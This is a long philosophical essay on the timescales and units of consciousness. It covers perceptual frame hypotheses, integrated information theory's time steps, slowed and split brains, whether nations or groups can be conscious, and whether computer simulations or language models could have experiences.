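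Studies of brain rhythms give the frame hypothesis some support. The alpha rhythm repeats about ten times a second, and people with a faster alpha rhythm are better at telling two flashes from one. In another experiment, speeding up the rhythm by stimulating the brain shortened the interval over which people experienced a related illusion, and slowing it down lengthened the interval. White replies that such rhythms could affect how the brain processes a stimulus without dividing experience into frames. In the studies that VanRullen reviewed, the phase of a rhythm just before a stimulus explained only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in what people perceived. White concludes that nobody has refuted the frame hypothesis, but that the evidence doesn't consistently support any particular frame duration.

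### Can a slow experience contain fast events?

The argument from thresholds relies on the premise that an experience must be brief to represent a brief event. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) reject this premise in *Time Slices*. They propose that the brain first analyses a scene unconsciously, with very fine timing, and then makes all the results conscious at once, sometimes hundreds of milliseconds after the stimulus. On their account, duration is one of those results and is stored as a label, so an experience can represent a flash as lasting 20 milliseconds without itself lasting 20 milliseconds.

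Herzog has since suggested that updates may be about 400 milliseconds apart. Nearly ten frames of a film would pass between updates, and on this theory unconscious processing has already used those frames to work out what moved and how fast. This also explains why slow updates needn't feel jerky. White describes a woman with brain damage who saw the world as a succession of still images and couldn't tell when to stop pouring tea. Her experiences may have lacked the label for motion that other people's contain.

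Discrete updates could also explain the colour phi illusion, which *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics during sustained conscious visual perception* (2023) describes. A disc of one colour flashes on a screen, followed by a disc of another colour in a different place. People see a single disc that moves across and changes colour on the way. Until the second disc appears, the brain has no information about where the first should go or what colour it should become, so it must fill in the movement and colour change afterwards. If people experienced nothing until after the second flash, the brain could work out both changes before they saw anything.

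*In the interest of saving time* (2018) argues that networks of neurons can't update perception in discrete steps as quickly as experience would require, and that the evidence also fits a continuous account. For example, experience might depend on a sliding window, so that what a person sees at each moment reflects roughly the preceding 100 milliseconds. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply that simple sliding windows can't explain illusions of motion. When the window has reached only the first flash, people should see a stationary disc, but they don't report seeing one.

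A defender of continuity could say that experience is continuous but delayed long enough for the brain to take the second flash into account. Or people might briefly see the stationary disc and then forget it. In 1992 the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that we couldn't tell from a person's reports whether an experience came late or came early and was then revised in memory. If they are right, this illusion can't show when an experience begins.

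Supporters of global workspace theory also favour a fairly slow process. *Time consciousness*, a 2021 paper, quotes their view that conscious perception combines information over about 100 milliseconds or more, while unconscious perception is much faster. They cite the rabbit illusion, in which quick taps at the wrist and then near the elbow feel like a small animal hopping up the arm. Later taps change where earlier ones seem to have landed.

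People may be able to notice differences as small as 5 milliseconds, and the brain may take 100 or 400 milliseconds to combine what it receives. But none of these figures directly measures the time step at which the parts of a brain have the most effect on one another.

### What supports IIT's 30 milliseconds?

Marshall and colleagues suggested a 30-millisecond step for minicolumns but did not calculate it. They support it by noting, with a citation to White's review, that it roughly matches estimates of the interval below which successive stimuli seem simultaneous or changing stimuli seem static.

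But White himself concluded that psychologist Ernst Pöppel's proposal of a 30-millisecond unit of experience lacks support. Pöppel relied partly on reaction times that seemed to cluster at 30-millisecond intervals, but such clusters can appear by chance. When another researcher generated 1,200 random values and sorted them into 30-millisecond bins, strong peaks appeared at about 45 and 90 milliseconds. Other reaction-time studies have found intervals from about 10 to 65 milliseconds.

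Even a reliable threshold of 30 milliseconds wouldn't establish the length of the step. In IIT, a unit's step is a window that looks back from the present and slides forward with every update of the finest parts, so the unit can change state at any of those updates. Events within a 30-millisecond step therefore need not seem simultaneous. A brain could also represent the order of two events 5 milliseconds apart by switching on different units for each order, just as it represents tiny differences in when a sound reaches each ear as differences in the sound's location. The shorter thresholds therefore don't rule out the conjecture, but a threshold of 30 milliseconds would be only weak evidence for it.

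### Looking for a peak in the brains of flies

A more direct approach is to calculate integrated information using time steps of many lengths and see which length gives the highest value. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) tried this with fruit flies, using the 2014 version of Φ, in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*.

They first simulated two units that influenced each other after a delay of 10 time steps. They measured the influence over longer and longer intervals in two ways. Skipping compares the state at one moment with the state one interval later. Downsampling averages activity within blocks of time and compares each block with the next. By both methods, Φ was highest at 10 steps, as it should have been. It was still highest at about 10 steps when they varied the delay at random between 9 and 11 steps, and when they added a third unit but analysed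 only two at a time. These checks matter because brains have memory, and researchers can never record every part of a brain.

Leung and Tsuchiya then used recordings from 15 places across the brains of 13 flies, both awake and under anaesthesia. They treated each pair of places as a system and each place as on or off, depending on whether its voltage was above its median.

| What they calculated | Skipping method | Downsampling method |
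| --- | --- | --- |
| Φ in awake flies | Tended to be higher at shorter intervals | Tended to be higher at longer intervals |
| Φ in anaesthetised flies | Same trend, lower values | Same trend, lower values |
| Φ awake relative to Φ under anaesthesia | Peaked at about 5 milliseconds | Highest at the shortest intervals |

So only the ratio of waking to anaesthetised Φ peaked at an intermediate step, not Φ itself, and the ratio did so by only one method. The peak was also shallow: on the curve Leung and Tsuchiya fitted, the difference between the logarithms of the waking and anaesthetised values was about 0.49 at 5 milliseconds and 0.43 at 1 millisecond.

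They suggest that problems with the data may have hidden a peak in Φ, and that dividing by the anaesthetised values partly cancelled those problems out. That could be right, but IIT says a system is conscious at the step where its integrated information is highest, which may not be the step where anaesthesia reduces it most. The analysis also relied on observed activity instead of interventions, and on pairs of recording sites that each combined signals from many neurons.

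The 5-millisecond figure lies between two known timescales. Signals take a few milliseconds to pass between connected neurons, and electrical recordings from flies' eyes suggest that flies can follow a light flickering up to 57 times a second, or once every 18 milliseconds. Leung and Tsuchiya note that the peak may reflect one of several timescales at which neurons interact. They would need behavioural tests of how flies perceive time to connect the peak with flies' experience, if flies have any.

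### A brain a million times slower

Suppose that every process in a person's brain took a million times longer. An exchange of signals that used to take 100 milliseconds would take about 28 hours. If her senses slowed too, her brain and senses would process as much in a day as they used to process in less than a tenth of a second.

Functionalists usually hold that only relative timing matters, so slowing everything equally doesn't change the mind. Fekete and colleagues, for example, say that a physical system implements a model if its parts and states match the model's one for one and change according to matching rules. A system can meet this definition whether each change takes a millisecond or a year.

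A variation on Chalmers's gradual replacement thought experiment supports this view. Suppose we slow a woman's brain by 1 per cent at a time and slow the world she perceives to match. She reasons as well as before, says the same things in the same order and never notices a change, because anything she could use to measure time has slowed too. It would be strange if her experience disappeared at some particular speed. But the argument relies on her reports, which would be the same whether or not her experience disappeared, so it can only make the disappearance seem implausible.

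Relativity also provides a partial argument. The brain of an astronaut travelling close to the speed of light runs very slowly as measured from Earth, and nobody thinks this makes her unconscious. So the speed that a distant observer measures can't be what matters. However, the astronaut's atoms slow down along with her neurons, so we can't infer from her case what would happen if neurons became slower while the atoms inside them kept their usual pace.

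We can't test the idea by cooling a brain either. Surgeons sometimes cool patients to about 18°C for heart operations, and the brain's electrical activity usually stops. But cold slows some processes more than others. A neuron adds up incoming signals when each arrives before the effect of earlier ones on its voltage leaks away. If the signals slow down more than the leak does, they no longer add up. Cooling therefore changes relative timing, which functionalists agree is important.

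### Does a mind have to keep up with the world?

Dennett argued in "Fast Thinking" (1987) that speed is part of what a mind does. He was responding to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. A creature has to work out what is happening soon enough to act on it. A correct calculation of the path of a ball flying towards someone's head is useless if it takes a week.

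Dennett's argument is convincing about intelligence. The slowed woman can't catch a ball, hold a conversation or avoid a fire, but she could do all these things again if her surroundings slowed down as much as she did. The argument therefore shows that speed relative to the world matters for intelligence, but not that a mind needs any particular number of operations per second.

The argument is weaker when applied to consciousness. A dreamer doesn't keep up with the world either, yet she has experiences. Someone who thinks that experience depends on a creature's dealings with its surroundings could reply that the dreamer, unlike the slowed woman, can wake up and deal with them. But it seems unlikely that whether the slowed woman feels pain now depends on whether she could dodge a ball later. Informational closure would also count against her being conscious, because a brain that can't follow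 its surroundings carries little information about them. If her brain and surroundings were matched in speed again, that objection would disappear too.

### Slowing the neurons but not their parts

Marshall and colleagues count time in updates and say that IIT doesn't need to treat space and time as fundamental. If every update of a system's finest parts took a million times longer, its transition probability matrix would stay the same. The same units would have the highest φs, and the cause-effect structure would be the same. According to IIT, the experience would therefore be the same, even though a 30-millisecond step would now last more than eight hours.

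But this follows only if the finest parts slow down too. Suppose we change the noisy swapping pair, whose φs was 1.37, so that each switch copies the other at random in only about one of every thousand updates and otherwise keeps its own state. With both switches off, the pair's φs over a single update falls to about 0.001. Each switch alone scores close to 1, because its present state almost completely determines its next one.

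The pair could still be a complex if it scored more than 1 at some longer step, but that seems unlikely because the copying now happens at unpredictable moments. So under the original formula, slowing the switches would probably turn one tiny conscious system into two. The revised formula would give each switch a score near zero at the shortest step, because the switch hardly changes, so a longer step might score higher.

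A functionalist who describes only the order in which the switches affect each other may see no important difference between the fast and slow pairs. Under IIT, what a part does while it waits matters, because the theory compares every time step, not just the one at which the two systems look alike.

### Slowing half a brain

Suppose instead that surgeons slow only the left half of a brain, by a factor of a thousand. A neuron in that half that used to fire ten times a second now fires once every 100 seconds. Signals from the left half hardly change from one second to the next, while those from the right half change thousands of times during a single response on the left. If one half receives SO and the other NO, the right half finishes processing its syllable long before it can receive any information about the other syllable.

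Functionalists must accept that something important has changed, because the timing between the halves is different. But each half has kept its internal timing, so functionalists could say that each now supports a separate mind, provided that half a brain has enough organisation for one.

IIT would probably also divide the brain, for a reason we can see in the noisy swapping pair. If A still copies B every time, but B copies A only about once in a thousand updates, the pair's φs over one update falls from 1.37 to less than 0.001, because A has almost no effect on B, even though B still strongly affects A. A longer step doesn't raise φs much, because A loses its original state at the next update, usually before B has copied it.

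Smaller differences in speed needn't have this effect. An ordinary brain takes different amounts of time to process sights and sounds, yet people usually experience a clap as one event. If the surgeons slowed the left half by only 1 per cent, the halves would still influence each other almost as before. A functionalist could say that the unity of the person's experience would weaken gradually as the surgeons slowed it further. IIT implies a sudden change when the whole brain no longer has a higher φs than either half, even if her behaviour doesn't change at that moment.

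The surgeons might try to reunite the halves by making the fast half pause after each step until the slow half caught up. Every signal would then arrive in its proper order, and the whole brain would work like an evenly slowed brain. Someone who thinks only the relative timing between steps matters should expect a single experience again. According to IIT, whether there was a single experience would depend on how the neurons in the fast half held their states during the pauses.

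## What follows for groups of people and for computers?

The citizens of a country affect one another as neurons do, though more slowly. If the finance minister had announced a different tax rate this morning, millions of people would spend their money differently tomorrow. A nation therefore meets the condition set by the dependence claim, and it has far more possible states than any of its members. Anyone who accepts that claim but doubts that nations have experiences needs another reason for the doubt, such as that a nation is the wrong scale.

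### Can a conscious thing have conscious parts?

Putnam faced this problem in 1967, when he proposed that pain is a functional state of an organism. He didn't want to count a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain, even if the swarm as a whole had the right organisation. So he added the condition that an organism capable of pain has no parts that separately have the kind of organisation pain requires. Applied to consciousness in general, the condition is that nothing conscious has conscious parts.

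Block gave a counterexample to Putnam's condition in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978). He imagined a region of space where tiny intelligent beings fly ships the size of elementary particles, so that the ships behave exactly as particles do. A woman who settles there eats and breathes matter made of these ships, and after some years her body contains nothing else. Her neurons work as they always did. Block thought that she would still have a mind, although her whole body is now made of ships with conscious crews, and that Putnam's condition was therefore too strong.

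The same paper contains Block's best-known case against functionalism. Block imagines that the government of China gives a billion people two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body. Each person follows a few simple instructions, and together they carry out the table of states that describes a human mind. (In many later versions, each person plays the part of one neuron.) For an hour the body behaves as a person would. A functionalist who describes minds at the scale of these roles has to say that the whole system feels pain when something hits the body's foot, which Block found very hard to believe.

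In both stories conscious beings fill small roles in a larger organisation, yet most people probably find it much easier to accept that the settler is conscious than that the nation is. Scale may explain the difference. The crews work at a much smaller scale than the settler's neurons, which still exist and still affect one another, whereas the citizens with radios replace the neurons. Someone who thinks neurons are the right units can therefore accept that the settler is conscious and deny that the nation is, but she then has to explain why people can't be the units of a mind when neurons can.

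### Is the United States conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that materialists don't need a story about radios, because an ordinary country already raises the problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If materialism is true, a thing is conscious because of how its matter is organised and what that matter does.
2. Materialists have no good reason to limit consciousness to things built like humans. Rabbits are conscious, and oddly built aliens could be. One of Schwitzgebel's imaginary species has detachable limbs that think together by exchanging light signals, and another has millions of ants in its head instead of neurons.
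3. What people, rabbits and these aliens share is complex processing of information that serves goals and responds to the surroundings.
4. The United States has this too. Its members exchange huge amounts of information, and the country defends its borders, imports what it needs, counts its own population and answers messages from other countries.
5. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

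Schwitzgebel leaves it open whether to accept the conclusion or to treat it as a reason to doubt materialism.

The fourth step seems the weakest. When the United States answers a message, some official has read and understood it, but no ant understands what the alien says. We can explain the country's intelligent behaviour by the intelligence of its citizens, so that behaviour is poor evidence of a further mind. But this doesn't prove there is no further mind, and a materialist still needs a theory that implies there isn't.

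Many theories of consciousness have no rule for systems that overlap or sit inside one another. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, points out that global workspace theory lacks such a rule for workspaces. If a brain is conscious because it broadcasts information to many specialised parts, a country with national television might seem to qualify too. Supporters could reply that television is the wrong kind of broadcasting, but according to Albantakis nobody has defined broadcasting precisely enough to apply the theory to an arbitrary system.

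### Systems, subsystems and hives

Fekete and colleagues argue that every computational theory with a measure of consciousness faces the same difficulty, in three forms:

- **System and subsystem.** If a brain scores highly, so will many of its parts, such as the same brain without one neuron.
- **Embodiment.** The brain will also score highly together with things that contribute nothing, such as a wristwatch.
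- **Hive mind.** A collection of conscious systems, such as the passengers on a bus, will count as conscious too.

They consider giving up on measuring consciousness, accepting all the extra minds, or adding constraints to the measure. They choose the third, partly because they think all our intuitions and data suggest that consciousness arises only in single, indivisible minds. Our intuitions do suggest this, but it's hard to see what data could show that a busload of people lacks an experience of its own, since every report comes from one of the passengers.

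They propose that the measure should pick out "systemic" properties, which belong to a whole but not to its parts or to mere collections. We can look for these by asking whether a part would follow different dynamics if considered on its own. A citizen who moves to a remote cabin with enough food goes on thinking, sleeping and remembering, whereas a patch of cortex that loses its connections soon behaves very differently. By this rough test, a brain is much more of a whole than a nation is. But the difference is one of degree, since years alone in a cabin would change anyone. The test also barely distinguishes a whole brain from the same brain without one neuron.

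### When a group would replace its members

IIT handles all three forms with its exclusion postulate, which allows only the most integrated of several overlapping systems to be conscious. Almost nothing one citizen does can reach another within a step of 30 milliseconds, so cutting her off from the rest of the country would change very little, and the country's φs must be tiny. Each citizen's brain overlaps with the country and is far more integrated, so under IIT the brains are conscious and the country isn't.

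Putnam's condition always selects the parts over the whole, whereas IIT's rule selects whichever system has the higher φs. So if any member of the crews had a higher φs than the brain of Block's settler, that crew member would be conscious and the settler's brain as a whole would not be, even though her neurons would work exactly as before.

The limit on φs grows much more slowly than the number of neurons, so a country's size gives it little advantage over a single brain. If we treat each neuron as a two-state unit, the 2025 formula limits one brain's φs to about 31. All the brains in the United States contain more than 300 million times as many neurons, but their combined limit is only about 59. Real systems could score far below these limits. For a country to have a higher φs than its citizens, the links between them would need to be much stronger.

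Suppose engineers connect two people's brains with artificial fibres, one at a time. Say each brain has a φs of 10 and the linked pair has 9.99, so there are still two conscious people. The next fibre raises the pair's φs to 10.01. According to IIT, one new experience then replaces the two people's separate experiences, even though a single fibre hardly alters what either brain does. In principle, better communication could also replace the separate experiences of a nation's people with a single one.

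A defender can point to split-brain operations. If cutting the fibres between two hemispheres turns one mind into two, the change may happen at a particular fibre, and joining two brains would reverse it. Any theory on which there is always a definite number of minds implies a jump somewhere. That is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why the two original minds have to end, since they could continue alongside a third, shared mind. The exclusion postulate rules this out. Someone who allows overlapping minds avoids the sudden loss of the two people, but needs another answer to the hive-mind problem.

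### A computer that swaps two bits

In a computer, two parts of a program can depend on each other even though the circuits that represent them have no direct connection. Suppose we want to simulate the swapping pair, in which each of two switches copies the other. We could build a small machine with four memory cells, where cell A represents the first switch and cell B the second. The other two are a register, through which every value has to pass, and a spare cell. At each tick of a clock, a counter selects one copying operation. Here is what happens if A starts on and the other cells start off:

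| Tick | Operation | A | B | Spare | Register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The register copies A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | The spare cell copies the register | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The register copies B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A copies the register | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | The register copies the spare cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | B copies the register | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

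The counter then starts again. If we look at the machine once every six ticks, A and B swap states exactly as the switches do.

If we look at every tick instead, we see one cell affect one other, and nothing goes the other way. The counter affects all the cells, but no cell affects the counter. So we can always divide a group of cells, with or without the counter, by cutting a connection that carries no influence at that tick, and every such group has a φs of 0. By the original formula, a single cell that keeps its state scores 1.

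IIT's analysis also covers longer steps, so a defender of the simulation could propose a step of six ticks. At that scale, A and B have the same transition table as the swapping pair, whose original φs was 2. But the rules for units in *Intrinsic units* seem to exclude this description, because everything passes through one register. If the register is outside both units, it has to carry influence in both directions between A and B, but the rules allow an outside part to serve only one unit. If the register is part of one unit, that unit's parts must be integrated with one another, but they aren't integrated over single ticks.

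We could also reprogram the counter so that the machine leaves A and B as they are. It would then simulate the self-copying pair, whose switches never affect each other. Someone who saw only the simulated switches would see a complete change in what depends on what. But the cells would be the same and would still have no direct connections.

### What Findlay and colleagues found

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT's principles to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. One system in each pair was a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and can therefore run different programs. The computer simulated the other system with full functional equivalence. Comparing the two requires working out the cause-effect structures of the complexes in each.

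The computer's cause-effect structure didn't match that of the integrated system it simulated. Albantakis, who worked on the analysis, describes the two as fundamentally different. Findlay and colleagues also showed that this held whatever function the simulated system performed. They infer that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating each of her neurons, without having her experience.

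According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a physical computer would probably split into many parts with little causal structure rather than form one causal whole, whatever software it ran. The six-tick machine does this on a very small scale.

The inference from small machines to real ones is plausible, since real processors also pass many values through shared parts, but nobody can calculate φs for a real processor. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) conclude only that the functions a computer performs don't make it conscious. They say researchers still have to study whether its own causal powers could. On this view, a chip might contain some small complexes with faint experiences unrelated to the program.

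The 2025 change to φs complicates the comparison too, because error-free units now score 0. If neither system ever made errors, neither would have any experience at that scale, so the comparison couldn't show that the computer lacks an experience the simulated system has. Showing this under the new formula would require a simulated system whose next state is somewhat uncertain.

None of this counts against silicon as a material. *What we are is more than what we do* adds that an artificial brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Each artificial neuron would need to be a physical part with its own connections, rather than a few numbers that a shared processor updates in turn.

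Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two questions that people often confuse: whether computational organisation determines consciousness, and whether a digital machine could be conscious. IIT's proponents deny that computational organisation determines consciousness, but they don't rule out a conscious digital machine, provided its hardware has the right structure. Someone else might accept that computational organisation determines consciousness but deny that a digital machine could be conscious, for instance because she thinks the relevant computation has to be analogue.

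### Would a good enough simulation count?

A common objection to conscious computers is that simulated water doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain wouldn't make anything conscious. This assumes that consciousness is like wetness. Ma and Kanai mention chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plant cells. A simulated chloroplast produces no real sugar, because making sugar requires the right molecules. If consciousness also depends on the right molecules, digital simulations of brains won't be conscious. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add, because adding requires only the right organisation.

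Kanai and Ma therefore ask what a simulation would have to share with a brain if consciousness were more like adding. They set four conditions:

1. The simulation's states and transitions must physically exist in the machine and do causal work there.
2. Each of its states must lead to the state that corresponds to the brain's next state.
3. It must respond to interventions, including interventions on its internal parts, as the brain would.
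4. It must include whatever else belongs to the relevant organisation, such as a body or surroundings.

If consciousness depends only on organisation, a simulation that meets all four conditions has whatever conscious properties the brain has. They acknowledge that the proof of this result is almost immediate. The hard part is defining "the same organisation" and showing that consciousness depends on it.

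No computer will match a brain exactly, so they also give an approximate version. If two organisations differ by less than a small amount ε, the experiences differ by less than L × ε, where L is a fixed number. This assumes that small changes in organisation never cause large changes in experience. IIT's supporters needn't accept that assumption, since one extra fibre turned two subjects into one in the case of the two linked brains. Nobody knows how to measure L or either kind of difference for a real brain.

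Kanai and Ma apply the same reasoning to Block's billion people. They expect many such arrangements to fail the conditions, for instance because the signals are too sparse in time or because the people lack internal mechanisms like the brain's. But if a nation met every condition of the correct theory, they think its strangeness would no longer be a reason to deny that it was conscious.

Whether the six-tick machine passes the third condition depends on which interventions count. If we switch A on at the start of a cycle, B is on six ticks later, as it would be in the swapping pair. But if we switch A on just after the third tick, the machine overwrites A at the fourth, and the change has no lasting effect. Nothing in the swapping pair corresponds to this, so the machine passes only if we exclude interventions in the middle of a cycle.

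Kanai and Ma count only interventions that belong to the system's own physical organisation. The machine's ticks seem to belong to it as much as its cycles do, so this restriction doesn't obviously exclude the awkward case. A defender could reply that brains also have brief moments when an intervention has no effect, such as just after a neuron has fired. If those moments don't disqualify a description of the brain in longer steps, the ticks shouldn't disqualify a description of the machine in cycles.

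### Do the parts have to be real things?

Derek Shiller, who took part in the exchange with St Jules about silent neurons, proposed a middle course in *Functionalism, Integrity, and Digital Consciousness* (2024). He argued that even if consciousness comes from functional organisation, not every system that has the organisation on paper is conscious. The things that fill the functional roles must themselves have a certain integrity, for which he proposed three conditions:

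- There must be a straightforward relation between the things that fill the roles and the material parts of the system.
- Those things must play their roles because of their own internal causal powers.
- They must continue to exist over time.

A neuron does well on all three conditions. It is a definite piece of matter, it fires because of what happens in its own membrane, and it usually lasts for years. Shiller argues that current artificial neural networks fail these conditions. In a typical network, an artificial "neuron" is a number that the hardware computes when needed. The number doesn't act on anything until a processor reads it, and the machine may soon use the same memory for something unrelated.

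Cells A and B in the six-tick machine do better, since each is a definite part that lasts. But they do poorly on the second condition, because each cell's influence on the other depends on the counter and the register.

These conditions give a functionalist a principled way to reject arbitrary groupings of states, like the ones Putnam used to find a mind in a rock. The second condition is the hardest to apply, since no neuron works entirely by its own powers either. It needs blood, and other cells to clear away the chemicals it releases. Shiller needs to distinguish that kind of support from what a processor does for a stored number. One possible distinction is that blood keeps a neuron working without determining what signal it sends, whereas the processor carries out the calculation itself.

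### Which scale of the machine counts?

The two sides could agree about every physical event in the six-tick machine. They could agree that A and B have no direct effect on each other at any single tick but swap states over a full cycle. Kanai and Ma also agree with IIT's supporters that the relevant structure must belong to the machine itself and not to an observer's description. They disagree about whether the dependence over a full cycle counts.

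| View | Which scale counts | What follows for A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IIT | The one with the highest φs, among units that are integrated within themselves | Probably separate, because its rules for units seem to exclude the six-tick description |
| Kanai and Ma | Any scale whose states are real distinctions in the machine, and perhaps several at once | They may have the same organisation as the swapping pair |
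| Shiller | One at which lasting material parts fill the roles by their own powers | They last, but other parts do most of the work |

Kanai and Ma make two objections to IIT's approach. First, they think that treating the hardware elements as the units is already an outsider's choice. A unit might instead be a combination of many hardware variables, if that fitted the machine's own behaviour better. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because IIT does allow larger units, provided their parts are integrated. Kanai and Ma would have to show either that the parts of a simulated neuron are integrated or that they don't need to be.

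Their second objection is that the case against simulated minds depends on the exclusion postulate, though they don't claim the postulate is false. If a machine can be conscious at more than one scale, a simulated mind could exist at the scale of the program, whatever happened among the circuits. But even then, the rules for units could still disqualify the program's parts.

The choice of scale can greatly change the answer for current language models, the programs behind chatbots. Chandaria and colleagues turned their five levels of description into a statistical model. In their illustrations, the probability that such a program has the capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. This spread shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions people put in, including which level they think matters. Chandaria and colleagues warn that it isn't a measured range.

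Scale also affects how many subjects there would be. Chandaria and colleagues report that Chalmers (2026) has asked what a person is talking to when she talks to a language model. It could be the model itself, one piece of hardware that runs it, a "thread" that lasts for a single conversation, or a "virtual instance" that persists from one conversation to the next. One chip can work on many conversations at once, and each of those conversations can be spread across many chips. If the threads were conscious, one chip could support parts of hundreds of subjects at once. If only the hardware could be conscious, starting another conversation needn't change the number of subjects.
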